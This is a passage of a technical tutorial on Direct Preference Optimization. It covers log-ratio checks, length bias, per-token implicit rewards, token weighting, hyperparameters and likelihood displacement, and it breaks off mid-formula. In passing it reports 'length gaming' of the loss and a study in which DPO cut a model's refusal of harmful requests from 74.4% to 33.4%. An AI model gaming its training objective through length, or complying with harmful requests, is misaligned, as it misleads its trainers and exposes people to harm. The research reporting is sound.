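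Checking that the first logged loss is 0.693 does not catch several of these mistakes. If the shift is missing, the policy and the reference model are wrong in the same way, so every log-ratio is zero and the loss still starts at 0.693. A stronger test is to sample an output, record each token's log-probability during sampling, and then score the same sequence with the function. The two totals should agree up to rounding. For Janus-Pro images, this test has to run without classifier-free guidance because guided samples come from a different distribution. A rougher check is to compare the score with uniform guessing over the 16,384 codebook entries, which gives −9.70 per visual token and about −5,590 per image. A trained model should score clearly higher than this on its own samples.

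Rounding can also make the subtraction inaccurate. In bfloat16, a 16-bit number format common in training, neighboring values around −2,653 are 16 apart, so a log-ratio of 5 can come out as zero. Computing the log-softmax and the sums in 32-bit precision avoids this.

### Where two outputs diverge

Take a photograph of a red bus and two answers that differ only in the last word, "The bus is red" (chosen) and "The bus is blue" (rejected). Leaving the end token aside, the two models assign these probabilities to the last word:

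| | "red" | "blue" |
|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| Policy | 0.45 | 0.10 |
| Log-ratio | +0.405 | −0.916 |
| Implicit reward at β = 0.1 | +0.041 | −0.092 |

The margin is 0.132 and the loss is 0.629. The table omits the first three words because they have the same context in both answers. If training has raised the log-probability of "The bus is" by 0.7, that 0.7 is in both log-ratios and cancels. The gradient cancels too, so tokens in the shared beginning get no net push. The *Guide* describes the gradient as pushing every chosen token up and every rejected token down, which is true only of the two sums separately.

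The softmax normalizer also cancels at the last word. Both log-probabilities come from the same softmax, so their difference is the difference of two logits, $z_{\text{red}} - z_{\text{blue}}$. The loss acts directly on those two logits and changes the logit for "green" only through the parameters that all the logits share.

After the first difference between the answers, the terms for later words may not cancel, even where the words are identical. Suppose both answers continue with "and". The reference model gives "and" a probability of 0.20 after either color, while the policy gives it 0.22 after "red" and 0.15 after "blue". The two occurrences contribute +0.095 and −0.288, which lowers the loss from 0.629 to 0.612 even though both answers contain the word. Similarly, in "Two dogs are lying on the sofa" and "Two dogs and a cat are lying on the sofa", only the terms for "Two dogs" are certain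 to cancel, although the answers also share their last five words.

Two images generated separately from one caption usually diverge within the first few visual tokens. After that, even if a patch of sky has the same index in both images, its context differs, so its log-ratio can differ too.

When the chosen and rejected outputs differ less, more of the training signal falls on the tokens that make one better than the other. In *Bridging and Modeling Correlations in Pairwise Data for Direct Preference Optimization*, Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 correct only the undesirable parts of each rejected answer, with the chosen answer as a guide. The corrected version then served as the chosen output. Doing the opposite, damaging a good answer to make a rejected one, gave notably worse results.

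### How length changes the loss

Because the log-ratio is a sum, a small change per token adds up. Suppose two outputs have equal length, and the log-ratio per token is on average 0.01 nats higher for the chosen one. (A nat is the unit of natural logarithms, and 0.01 nats is a change of about 1% in a token's probability.) With β = 0.1, the results are:

| Tokens per output | Margin | Loss | Gradient weight |
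|---|---|---|---|
| 60, a short answer | 0.060 | 0.664 | 0.485 |
| 576, a Janus-Pro image | 0.576 | 0.446 | 0.360 |
| 4,096, a 1,024 × 1,024 image at the same compression | 4.096 | 0.017 | 0.016 |

The same 1% shift barely changes the loss for a short answer but reduces it almost to zero for a large image. At 4,096 tokens, the gradient weight has dropped from 0.5 to 0.016, so the pair contributes little further training, even though a viewer might see no difference in the model's images. A value of β that works for text therefore can't be assumed to work for images, and in a model trained on both, the two tasks produce gradients of very different sizes.

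A difference in length between the two outputs of a pair also affects the margin. If training lowers the log-probability of every token by 0.02 in both outputs, a chosen output of 20 tokens has a log-ratio of −0.4 and a rejected output of 100 tokens has a log-ratio of −2.0. With β = 0.1, the margin is 0.16, even though the change per token is the same in both outputs. If the chosen outputs are usually longer, the policy can likewise raise the margin by making every token of a long answer slightly more likely.

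The *Guide* gives a different explanation, that the loss may favor short answers because longer sequences have lower log-probabilities. This is right for losses without a reference model. In DPO, however, every log-ratio starts at zero regardless of length, so the bias appears only as training changes the log-ratios.

### Summing and averaging

Length-normalized variants divide each log-ratio by the number of tokens in its output:

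$$\hat r_{\mathrm{LN}}(x, y) = \frac{\beta_{\mathrm{LN}}}{|y|} \sum_{t=1}^{|y|} \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

In the pair with 20 and 100 tokens, both averages are −0.02, so the false margin vanishes. *Limite 1B* (2026), a technical report on a language model, uses this form with $\beta_{\mathrm{LN}} = 5$. This coefficient is on a different scale from the usual 0.1 because it multiplies an average instead of a sum. Averaging with 5 is equivalent to summing with 0.1 for an output of 50 tokens, and to summing with 0.0087 for one of 576. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) also distinguishes between a coefficient per token and a coefficient per response, and it counts the end token in the length whenever the loss scores it.

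For images of a fixed size, averaging the token log-probabilities instead of summing them only changes the scale. All Janus-Pro images have 576 tokens, so summing with β = 0.1 gives the same loss as averaging with $\beta_{\mathrm{LN}}$ = 57.6. There is no length bias to remove because the two images being compared have the same length.

For text, averaging departs from the derivation. It amounts to a separate penalty, $\beta_{\mathrm{LN}}/|y|$, for every output. Solving for the optimal policy again with that penalty leaves an extra $\beta_{\mathrm{LN}}/|y|$ in the reward, which a constant β would have hidden in the part that cancels. A loss that followed the derivation would therefore need this term inside the sigmoid:

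$$\beta_{\mathrm{LN}}\left(\frac{1}{|y_w|} - \frac{1}{|y_l|}\right)$$

With $\beta_{\mathrm{LN}} = 5$ and lengths of 20 and 100, it equals 0.2, more than the false margin that averaging removed. The loss in *Limite 1B* does not include it, so the result is no longer the optimum of the original objective, though averaging may still be a reasonable choice in practice.

A different correction keeps the sum but equalizes the number of terms. *Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence* (2024) randomly samples as many tokens from each output as the shorter one contains. In the example, it would keep all 20 chosen tokens and 20 of the 100 rejected ones, so both sums are −0.4. The drawback is that each step ignores most of the longer answer.

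The evidence for normalizing by length is mixed. *SimPO* (2024) introduced a loss that drops the reference model and scores an output by its average log-probability. Its appendix also tests averaging in DPO itself, which improved results significantly in only one setting, with the Mistral-Base model, where the preference data had a strong length bias. The *Guide* warns that averaging reduces length gaming but can hurt instruction following, and describes the plain sum as more common in production, though it cites no measurements for either claim. Averaging therefore seems worth trying when chosen answers are systematically longer or shorter than rejected ones, and less useful otherwise.

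### A reward for every token

Multiplying one term of the log-ratio by β gives a per-token implicit reward:

$$\hat r_t = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

These rewards add up to the implicit reward of the whole output. The original derivation of DPO does not interpret them individually, since it treats a complete answer as a single choice. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024) did so in *From r to Q* by treating generation as a series of decisions. The state $s$ is the prompt plus the tokens so far, an action $a$ is the next token, and the new state is the old one with that token added.

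Two quantities from reinforcement learning describe the best policy in such a process. The value $V^*(s)$ is the highest average total that a policy can still collect from state $s$, counting rewards minus the KL penalty. The Q-function $Q^*(s, a)$ is the total from choosing token $a$ now and continuing optimally, including the reference model's term for that token, $\beta \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a \mid s)$. The optimal policy is then

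$$\pi^*(a \mid s) = e^{(Q^*(s,a) - V^*(s))/\beta}, \qquad V^*(s) = \beta \log \sum_a e^{Q^*(s,a)/\beta}$$

This is a softmax with $Q^*/\beta$ as the logits. Any language model's logits can therefore serve as an optimal Q-function for some per-token reward, and DPO fits the one whose reward best explains the labels. Combining this formula with the definition of $Q^*$ gives

$$\beta \log \frac{\pi^*(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a_t \mid s_t)} = r(s_t, a_t) + V^*(s_{t+1}) - V^*(s_t)$$

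A token's implicit reward is thus its own reward plus the change it makes in $V^*$, the value of the prospects for the rest of the output. In reinforcement learning, this quantity is called the advantage. When the implicit rewards are summed over an output, all the value terms cancel except $-V^*(s_0)$, where $V^*(s_0)$ is the value of the prompt. Both outputs share this term, so it drops out of the loss as $\beta \log Z(x)$ did.

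A small example shows where the credit goes. A model describes a photograph of a red bus in two words, first "red" or "blue", then "bus" or "car". The reference model gives each word a probability of 0.5, β is 1, and the reward is 1 for "red bus" and 0 for anything else. The per-token implicit rewards of the optimal policy are:

| Output | First word | Second word | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| red bus | +0.263 | +0.380 | +0.643 |
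| red car | +0.263 | −0.620 | −0.357 |
| blue bus | −0.357 | 0 | −0.357 |
| blue car | −0.357 | 0 | −0.357 |

Adding $\log Z$ = 0.357 to each sum recovers the rewards of 1 and 0. "Red" gets credit because the good outcome is still possible after it. No continuation of "blue" has a reward above 0, so "blue" gets the whole penalty. "Car" gets no penalty after "blue", although it is just as wrong there as after "red".

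### What labels on whole outputs leave open

The rewards in this example were for complete outputs, and many sets of per-token rewards add up to the same totals. One version gives 1 to "bus" after "red" and 0 to everything else. Another gives 1 to "red" immediately and −1 to "car" after it. Both versions give each of the four outputs the same total, so they imply the same preferences and can't be distinguished with any amount of preference data. They also lead to the same optimal policy and the table above. In general, adding any function $\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)$ to the per-token rewards changes neither the preferences nor the policy, provided that $\Phi$ is zero for finished outputs.

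The same problem affects separate reward models. Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2024) proved in *A Critical Look At Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation* that a reward model trained only on complete sequences may assign arbitrary scores to partial ones. In their extreme case, every token before the last has a reward of zero, so using these scores to steer a frozen model token by token could change only its choice of the final token. In *RED*, Li, Li and colleagues (2024) used this freedom to reward each token by the change it caused in the reward model's score. These rewards add up to the original total, up to a term that depends only on the prompt, so the optimal policy stays the same.

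Once the policy is fixed, DPO's per-token rewards are determined, because the probabilities at each position must sum to one. But they are only one of many ways to divide the total among the tokens, and they measure how each token changes the output's prospects. Concluding from a low value that a word is wrong requires separate evidence.

Rafailov and colleagues used DPO to train Pythia, a language model with 2.8 billion parameters, to summarize Reddit posts, then edited correct summaries to contain errors. In one, they changed a job offer from 38k to 250k and an entry-level position to a management position. When they colored each token by its implicit reward, the false salary and the false position stood out, while the other tokens kept similar values. The second error stood out even though it came after the first. Two further examples, with a false "busted knee" and a false "iPhone", showed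 the same pattern. The model had learned which words mattered from labels that applied only to whole summaries. This is a qualitative result from a few displayed examples, with no error rate or comparison, and the researchers call for a larger study.

A second test was quantitative but less direct. If the policy's logits act as a Q-function, searching for likely outputs should also find outputs with high reward. On 256 test posts, keeping the five most likely partial summaries at each step, instead of one, raised the rate at which GPT-4 preferred the model's summaries to the reference summaries by 10–15%. With more than five, quality fell and the summaries became much longer.

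Jiang and colleagues are more skeptical that DPO can pick out the words that matter. They argue that weighting every token equally in the sum may give too little emphasis to small differences, even between carefully matched answers. They also found that during DPO training, the policy usually assigned a low probability to the first token of a wrong passage but much higher probabilities to the tokens after it, since those fit what came before.

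### Weighting the tokens

Many variants replace the plain sum with a weighted one, $\sum_t c_t\,\hat r_t$, and differ mainly in where the weights $c_t$ come from. Li, He and colleagues (2024), in *2D-DPO*, had GPT-4 score every sentence on five criteria, such as correctness and clarity. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention*, had the model judge which of the two answers was better and took the weights from its attention to each token during that judgment. They report up to 4 points more than SimPO on AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which a language model compares answers with those of a fixed baseline model. *GAW-PO* (2026) only lowers weights, and only in the rejected output, to reduce the penalty on tokens whose suppression would interfere with good behavior. For outputs of very different length, *TAB-PO* (2026) also divides each weighted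 sum by the total of its weights.

Some improvements are small. With Qwen2-7B, Li and colleagues' method scored 30.3% on Arena-Hard, another benchmark with an automatic judge, compared with 29.4% for DPO, and the confidence intervals are about ±2 points. The method from *Token-level Direct Preference Optimization* (2024), which constrains the KL divergence at each token, scored 25.9% in the same comparison.

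*Autoregressive Direct Preference Optimization* (Oi, Ukai and colleagues, 2026) instead changes the loss to compare the two outputs position by position, or segment by segment, apply the log-sigmoid to each comparison, and then sum the results. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, this raised accuracy over DPO by 1.1 to 3.7 points for four models when each answer was split into 256 segments. Splitting each answer into two segments made two of the four models slightly worse. The method assumes that matching positions in the two outputs are comparable, which is often false for text. In the answers about the dogs, it would compare "are" with "and", then "lying" with "a".

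*Se-DPO* (Zhao, Wang and Wu, 2026) is the most detailed study of how token weights should change over time. It first tracks the per-token implicit rewards through ordinary DPO training of a 1.5-billion-parameter model, using 200 test examples and 15 checkpoints. Of the tokens with the largest rewards early on, positive or negative, only 56% still ranked highest at the end. Weights computed once, before training, would therefore go out of date.

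Se-DPO recomputes the weights at every step. A very small network computes each token's weight from the size of the token's implicit reward and the reference model's entropy at that position, which measures the model's uncertainty about the next token. The reasoning is that a large reward is a more reliable signal where the reference model was confident. The weights in each answer average 1, and for roughly the first 4% of training all equal 1, because the early rewards are mostly noise. The extra computation lengthened a training run from 97.1 to 103.7 minutes.

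The main results are for the 8-billion-parameter Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with preference labels from two different automatic judges, PairRM and ArmoRM:

| | AlpacaEval 2, win rate | Arena-Hard, win rate | MT-Bench, score out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 30.6% | 21.4% | 7.9 |
| DPO, PairRM labels | 41.7% | 30.4% | 8.0 |
| Se-DPO, PairRM labels | 47.2% | 42.6% | 7.4 |
| DPO, ArmoRM labels | 40.8% | 36.2% | 8.2 |
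| Se-DPO, ArmoRM labels | 50.6% | 43.3% | 6.9 |

The gains over DPO reach 9.8 points on AlpacaEval 2 and 12.2 on Arena-Hard. Freezing the weights after the first 4% of training gave only 41.2% and 38.3% with ArmoRM labels, which supports updating them. Answers also became about 21% longer on AlpacaEval 2, but length does not explain the whole gain, since the length-corrected score still rose from 38.2% to 47.4%.

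On MT-Bench, by contrast, Se-DPO scored below DPO with both sets of labels, and even below the model before preference training. With PairRM labels, it scored low in mathematics (3.9), reasoning (4.5) and coding (4.6), but above 9 in writing. Its results also depend heavily on when the weighting begins. A 3-billion-parameter model scored 28.8% on Arena-Hard with the default 4% delay, but 22.1% with no delay and 22.8% with a 20% delay, both below DPO's 23.2%.

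Weighting tokens also has a theoretical drawback. In the equation for the per-token reward, the values $V^*$ cancel along the output only because every token has the same β. When the weights differ, some of these values remain at each position. After the two outputs diverge, the remaining values depend on different contexts, so they don't cancel between the outputs either. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge this and describe their loss as an approximation. Huang and colleagues similarly claim only a near-optimal policy for theirs. All of these token-weighting experiments used text, so they don't show whether the weights would help with visual tokens.

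## Choosing the settings and reading the training curves

DPO has fewer settings than reinforcement learning, but some of them interact, and the loss can fall even when they are poorly chosen. The main choices are the reference model, β, the learning rate, the number of passes over the data, which weights to train, and whether to add a second loss term for the chosen outputs.

### The reference model

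The reference model is usually the supervised fine-tuned checkpoint, which works best when it also produced the outputs in the pairs. Public datasets often contain answers from other models, to which the reference model may assign very low probabilities. In that case, Rafailov and colleagues first fine-tune the model on the chosen outputs with the ordinary next-token loss, then use the result as both reference model and starting policy. They did this for 170,000 dialogues whose answers came from an unknown model. When the chosen outputs are photographs, as in Rao and Rachuri's generation pairs, the equivalent step is to fine-tune the model on the photographs' visual tokens before starting DPO.

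The reference can also be a stronger model than the one in training. Liu, Liu and Cohan (2024), in *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization*, tested this with two 7-billion-parameter models on AlpacaEval 2. The first, built on Mistral 7B, scored 16.3% with itself as the reference, 20.3% with a stronger Mistral model, and 15.4% with the still stronger Llama-3-70B-Instruct. The second, built on Llama 2, scored 10.5% with itself as the reference, 11.2% with the Llama 3 model, and 7.9% with the Mistral model, which was below its score before DPO. They conclude that a stronger reference helps only if it resembles the model in training, but they have no measure that would predict this. With a different model as the reference, the log-ratios are not zero at the start, so the first loss is no longer ln 2.

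A frozen reference model always gives the same log-probabilities for the same pair, so one pass over the data before training can store them as two numbers per pair. The reference model then takes up no memory during training. The stored values can't be reused if the reference changes during training. TR-DPO, for example, either blends the policy's weights into the reference model or periodically replaces the reference with the policy (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization: Datasets, Theories, Variants, and Applications*). Updating the reference matters more when the model generates new outputs during training. In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that answers to mathematics problems collapsed in length when the reference stayed fixed.

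### β, the learning rate and the number of passes

β determines how far the log-ratios of a pair must spread before the pair stops contributing. The gradient weight drops to 0.12 at a margin of 2. With β = 0.1, that margin requires a difference of 20 between the two log-ratios, and with β = 0.01 it requires 200. A smaller β therefore lets the policy move much further from the reference model.

In the same paper, Liu and colleagues varied β while using each model as its own reference. The two ranking columns are for the Mistral-based model. One gives the share of held-out pairs in which the chosen output had the higher implicit reward, and the other gives the share in which it had the higher probability.

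| β | Mistral-based, AlpacaEval 2 | Ranked correctly by implicit reward | Ranked correctly by probability | Llama-2-based, AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 7.6% | – | 43.5% | 8.5% |
| 0.1 | 14.0% | 71.8% | 49.5% | 9.4% |
| 0.05 | 13.3% | 74.4% | 51.3% | 10.0% |
| 0.02 | 16.1% | 74.6% | 54.4% | 10.5% |
| 0.01 | 16.3% | 75.1% | 60.5% | 7.9% |
| 0.005 | 12.4% | 76.6% | 70.4% | degenerate text |

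The best values of β, 0.01 and 0.02, are well below the common default of 0.1 but close to the point of failure. Ranking accuracy can't be used to detect this failure. For the Mistral-based model, both kinds of accuracy were highest at β = 0.005, where the quality of its answers had already dropped. The drop seems to come from a few tokens whose probabilities changed enormously at low β. The token that ends an answer lost the most probability, so answers became longer. The KL penalty applies to whole sequences and does little to prevent such extreme changes.

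Low β can also break the format of an output. *Direct Preference Density Alignment for Conversational Audio Equalization* (2026) reports that, on a task that requires strictly structured output, DPO with a low β produced malformed outputs, while GRPO kept the format every time, even without a KL penalty. GRPO samples from the current policy, and in this experiment every malformed sample received a reward of −1. DPO trains only on its fixed pairs, so it doesn't directly penalize format errors that are absent from those pairs.

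The learning rate controls how fast the policy moves. The gradient is proportional to β, but optimizers such as Adam and RMSprop rescale each update by the recent size of the gradients, so dividing β by ten does not make the steps ten times smaller. Rafailov and colleagues used RMSprop with β = 0.1, 64 pairs per batch and a learning rate of $10^{-6}$, reached after 150 warm-up steps. Lanchantin and colleagues often saw DPO runs suddenly diverge and found that it helped to increase Adam's epsilon, a small constant in the denominator of the update. If epsilon is too small, Adam keeps taking nearly full-size steps, made up mostly of noise, when the gradient is close to zero.

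One pass over the data is a sensible starting point. In *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to summarize Reddit posts with β = 0.01. GPT-4 preferred the trained model's summaries to the original model's in 51.8% of cases after one pass, 45.0% after two and 34.7% after four. More passes can be safe if you choose the checkpoint using held-out data, as Liu, Liu and Cohan did in their three-pass runs.

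### Full or low-rank training

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes the original weights and trains a small correction to them. For a 4,096 × 4,096 weight matrix, the correction is the product of a 4,096 × 16 matrix and a 16 × 4,096 matrix, which together have 0.8% as many entries as the original. The user chooses the rank, which is 16 in this example. LoRA suits DPO because switching off the correction restores the starting model, which can then serve as the reference without a second copy in memory.

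LoRA does not prevent overtraining, since Pipano and colleagues used it in all their runs, including the one that fell to 34.7%. Full training of a multimodal model usually leaves some parts frozen. In the vision-language experiments on ACPO discussed below, the team trained the whole language model but froze the image encoder and the connector. Neither team compared low-rank with full training. For image generation, the visual tokenizer has to stay frozen because retraining it would change what the stored integers represent.

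### The original experiments on text

Rafailov and colleagues first tested DPO on a task with a known reward. They trained GPT-2-large, a small language model, to continue the first few words of an IMDb film review so that the review was positive. A sentiment classifier supplied the true reward. For each of 25,000 prompts, they sampled four continuations and formed all six possible pairs, giving 150,000 pairs in total.

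The DPO paper then compares DPO, trained with β at 0.05, 0.1, 1 and 5, with PPO, trained with four different KL targets, measuring the average reward and the KL divergence every 100 steps. Plotting reward against KL divergence shows how much reward each method gains for a given distance from the reference model. DPO had the higher reward at every KL value, even when PPO had direct access to the true reward. Because both methods pursue the same objective, this means DPO optimized it better on this simple task.

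The second task was summarizing Reddit posts, with human preferences from the TL;DR dataset and the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J. GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries to human-written ones about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for PPO at its best sampling temperature. DPO used β = 0.5 with almost no tuning. On news articles, which neither method had trained on, the rates were 36% for DPO and 26% for PPO. In a direct comparison, people preferred DPO's summaries to PPO's 58% of the time. GPT-4 preferred them 54% of the time with a prompt that asked for concise summaries, but 47% with a simpler prompt. Rewording the judge's prompt can therefore change a result by more than the four-point gap between DPO and PPO on Reddit posts.

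### Later comparisons with online methods

These results made DPO look at least as good as reinforcement learning. Later work on text found that DPO with a fixed dataset performs worse than methods that keep generating new outputs. To separate the effect of the loss from that of the data source, Lanchantin and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with the DPO loss on answers from three sources: the starting model (offline), a copy of the policy refreshed every few steps (semi-online), and the current policy (online). They compared all three with GRPO.

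| | Math500, accuracy | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 47.4% | 27.3% |
| Offline DPO | 53.7% | 53.2% |
| Semi-online DPO, refreshed every 10 steps | 57.2% | 81.6% |
| Online DPO | 58.7% | 83.1% |
| GRPO | 58.1% | 75.2% |

With fresh samples, DPO matched GRPO in mathematics and beat it on AlpacaEval 2. All three DPO rows use the same loss, so the weakness of offline DPO in this experiment is its stale data. Semi-online training kept nearly all of the benefit, and it is easier to run because it can generate many answers in parallel between refreshes.

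Zhang (2026) gives a different explanation in *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*. In controlled experiments, a key factor in iterative DPO's success was the separate preference model that labels its new outputs. An offline method that trains such a model and then transfers its judgments to the policy performed about as well as iterative DPO, with about 42% less training time. Xiao and colleagues cite a related finding that the implicit reward was on average 3% less accurate than a separate reward model on unfamiliar data. But in Lanchantin and colleagues' experiment, the offline and online pairs had labels from the same source, so an explicit judge alone does not close the gap. Zhang's and Lanchantin's findings are compatible if the judge helps most when it can rate outputs beyond the original pairs.

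### What to log

The loss combines several quantities that can move in opposite directions, so the loss curve alone is not enough to follow a run. The other useful curves are the margin, the share of pairs with a positive margin, the implicit reward of the chosen outputs, the implicit reward of the rejected outputs, and the KL divergence from the reference model. Computing the loss already produces all of these except the KL divergence. They are also worth computing on held-out pairs.

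KL divergence is the average log-ratio over the policy's own outputs, so the log-ratios of the dataset's outputs do not estimate it. Measuring it requires pausing training every few hundred steps, sampling from the policy on a fixed set of prompts, and averaging the samples' log-ratios. For this measurement, Janus-Pro images have to be sampled without classifier-free guidance. The same samples can be used to check for a loss of diversity. Lanchantin and colleagues note that they could have missed such a loss in offline DPO because they measured pre-generated answers, which did not come from the current model.

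| Pattern | Likely meaning | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| Loss stays near 0.693 and both rewards stay near zero | The policy is not learning, because of a low learning rate, frozen weights or pairs that contradict each other | Check that the model can fit ten pairs perfectly |
| Loss falls, chosen reward rises, rejected reward falls | Training works as intended | Confirm on samples |
| Loss falls and both rewards fall | Likelihood displacement | Read samples, then change the data or the loss |
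| Nearly all training pairs have a positive margin, but held-out loss rises | Overfitting | Use an earlier checkpoint or fewer passes |
| KL divergence climbs while held-out margins stay flat | The policy is drifting without learning the preference | Raise β or lower the learning rate |
| Rewards jump suddenly | Unstable updates | Lower the learning rate or raise Adam's epsilon |

The first pattern occurred in an attempt to train a unified model. At the very start of training, every margin is exactly zero, so the logged share of correctly ranked pairs depends on how the code treats ties.

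### Likelihood displacement

The worked pair from the derivation had β = 0.1 and reference log-probabilities of −40.0 for the chosen output and −38.0 for the rejected one. Two different training runs can reach the same margin from there:

| | Run A, chosen | Run A, rejected | Run B, chosen | Run B, rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability, policy | −38.5 | −41.0 | −43.0 | −45.5 |
| Log-ratio | +1.5 | −3.0 | −3.0 | −7.5 |
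| Implicit reward | +0.15 | −0.30 | −0.30 | −0.75 |

Both runs have a margin of 0.45, a loss of 0.493 and a gradient weight of 0.389, so only the separate reward curves for the chosen and rejected outputs show how they differ. In run A, the chosen output became 4.5 times as likely as before. In run B, it became one-twentieth as likely, and the margin grew only because the rejected output's probability fell even further.

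Run B is an example of likelihood displacement. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) introduced this term in *Unintentional Unalignment* for a fall in the average log-probability of chosen outputs while the loss goes down. *DPO-Shift* (2025) found the same fall on test data, which the model did not train on. The lost probability goes to other outputs. Razin and colleagues call the displacement benign if those outputs are as good as the chosen one, for example a rewording of it, and catastrophic if they are much worse.

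In their most serious example, they trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests, using pairs of its own answers. The model already refused most requests, so in over 70% of the pairs both answers were refusals. DPO lowered its refusal rate on the training prompts from 74.4% to 33.4%. Reducing the probability of the rejected refusal also reduced that of the preferred one, and the probability moved to answers that complied.

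### Why chosen outputs lose probability

Earlier researchers attributed the decline in the chosen outputs' log-probability to limited model capacity, the interaction of many training examples or tokens, and the supervised fine-tuning before DPO. A calculation supports the last as a partial cause. Averaged over samples from the reference model, the log-ratio is never positive, because it equals minus the KL divergence of the reference model from the policy. In the yes/no example with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.9, the average is −0.511. If fine-tuning has made the chosen outputs typical samples of the reference model, almost any later change lowers their average log-probability, so a mild decline is normal.

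Razin and colleagues showed that the preferred answer's probability can fall during training without any of the causes proposed earlier. They trained models on a single prompt with one-word answers. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, while the probability of "Yes" rose.

This happens because the chosen and rejected answers are similar. The output head stores a vector for every token, and a token's logit is the inner product of that vector with the hidden embedding, the vector that the transformer computes at that position. A DPO step moves the hidden embedding in the direction of the chosen token's vector minus the rejected token's. Suppose each token's vector is a single number, with −1 for the chosen token "No", −1.5 for the rejected token "Never" and +1 for "Yes". The chosen vector minus the rejected one is +0.5.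 Moving the hidden embedding by +0.5 changes the logits by −0.5 for "No", −0.75 for "Never" and +0.5 for "Yes". The margin between "No" and "Never" improves, but the only logit that rises is the one for "Yes", the opposite of the chosen answer.

For longer outputs, the hidden embeddings matter as well. Razin and colleagues derived a similarity measure from them, the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score:

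$$\mathrm{CHES}(y_w, y_l) = \Big\langle \sum_k h_k^{w},\; \sum_k h_k^{l} \Big\rangle - \Big\| \sum_k h_k^{w} \Big\|^2$$

Here $h_k^w$ and $h_k^l$ are the hidden embeddings from which the model predicts token $k$ of the chosen and the rejected output. The team trained on groups of 512 pairs, with scores that differed between groups. The higher a group's scores, the more the chosen log-probability fell. The number of edits between the two texts did not predict the size of the fall. Pairs that differ by only a few words are therefore not necessarily harmful, and they have the advantage of concentrating the training signal on the right tokens.

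Two other accounts concern the objective itself. According to *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025), a training step raises an output's likelihood only if its true chance of winning its comparisons is higher than the model currently implies. For example, an answer that wins 60% of its comparisons becomes less likely if the model implies 75%. Pipano and colleagues prove that the DPO loss also follows from a second objective, which penalizes departures from the reference model only on outputs in the dataset. If an output outside the dataset has at least as high a reward as every output in it, the optimum of that objective gives each output in the dataset at most 1/e, or about 37%, of its reference probability.

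### Remedies and their costs

The most direct remedy is to remove pairs whose outputs are too similar. In the refusal experiment, Razin and colleagues kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-normalized CHES scores, and refusal rates rose instead of falling. Keeping up to 15% also worked, but the problem returned when they kept more. Discarding at least 85% of the data is expensive when people have labeled it, but less so when a model generates and labels the pairs.

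A second remedy adds the ordinary cross-entropy loss on the chosen output:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} - \frac{\lambda}{|y_w|} \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)$$

The extra term pushes the chosen output's log-probability up regardless of the margin, but it weakens as the output gets longer. With λ = 1 and a chosen answer of 20 tokens, its slope is 0.05, about the same as the 0.039 of the DPO loss for the worked pair. For a 576-token image, the slope is only 0.0017, so a λ that works for answers may have almost no effect on images. Emu3, which generates images as tokens, was also trained with such a term.

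The evidence for this term is mixed. In the refusal experiment, it prevented the drop in refusals but raised them less than filtering did. Lanchantin and colleagues saw no benefit from it in online and semi-online training on mathematics, where the chosen log-probabilities had not fallen much. The term also makes results harder to interpret. If the chosen images are photographs, it amounts to further supervised training on photographs, which could improve the model even if the preference labels were useless.

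Another option is to change the divergence. Let $t$ be an output's probability under the policy divided by its probability under the reference model. KL divergence is the average of $t \log t$ over the reference model's outputs, and $t \log t$ is lowest at $t = 1/e$, the source of the 37% above. Pipano and colleagues replace it with $\tfrac{1}{2}(\log t)^2$, which is lowest at $t = 1$. In their loss, SquaredPO, the implicit reward becomes $\beta \log t / t$, so β in effect doubles when an output's probability halves. With DPO, 99.6% of the chosen outputs that lost probability in the first pass lost more in each of the next three. With SquaredPO, only 4.2% did, although chosen outputs still lost some probability on average.

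SquaredPO remained stable over four passes, with a win rate of 51.0% against the original model, compared with 34.7% for DPO. But that is hardly an improvement on the original model, and DPO was slightly ahead after one pass. The team used standard DPO settings and did not tune them for SquaredPO. The reward $\beta \log t / t$ peaks at $t = e$, so the loss discourages raising the chosen output's probability by more than a factor of 2.7, which is a tight limit for long outputs. For a 576-token image, it amounts to an average rise of 0.17% per token.

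### ACPO and the evidence from vision-language models

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ACPO*, studied displacement in models that answer questions about images. They argue that it is especially harmful there because a correct and an incorrect answer often name many of the same objects. Suppressing the incorrect answer can then weaken the correct words too, and the model falls back on what usually occurs in text. Their method, Asymmetric Constrained Preference Optimization, multiplies the rejected output's reward by a coefficient α:

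$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{ACPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\hat r(y_w) - \alpha\, \hat r(y_l)\big), \qquad \alpha = \frac{\hat r(y_w) - \delta\,(|y_w| + |y_l|)}{\hat r(y_l)}$$

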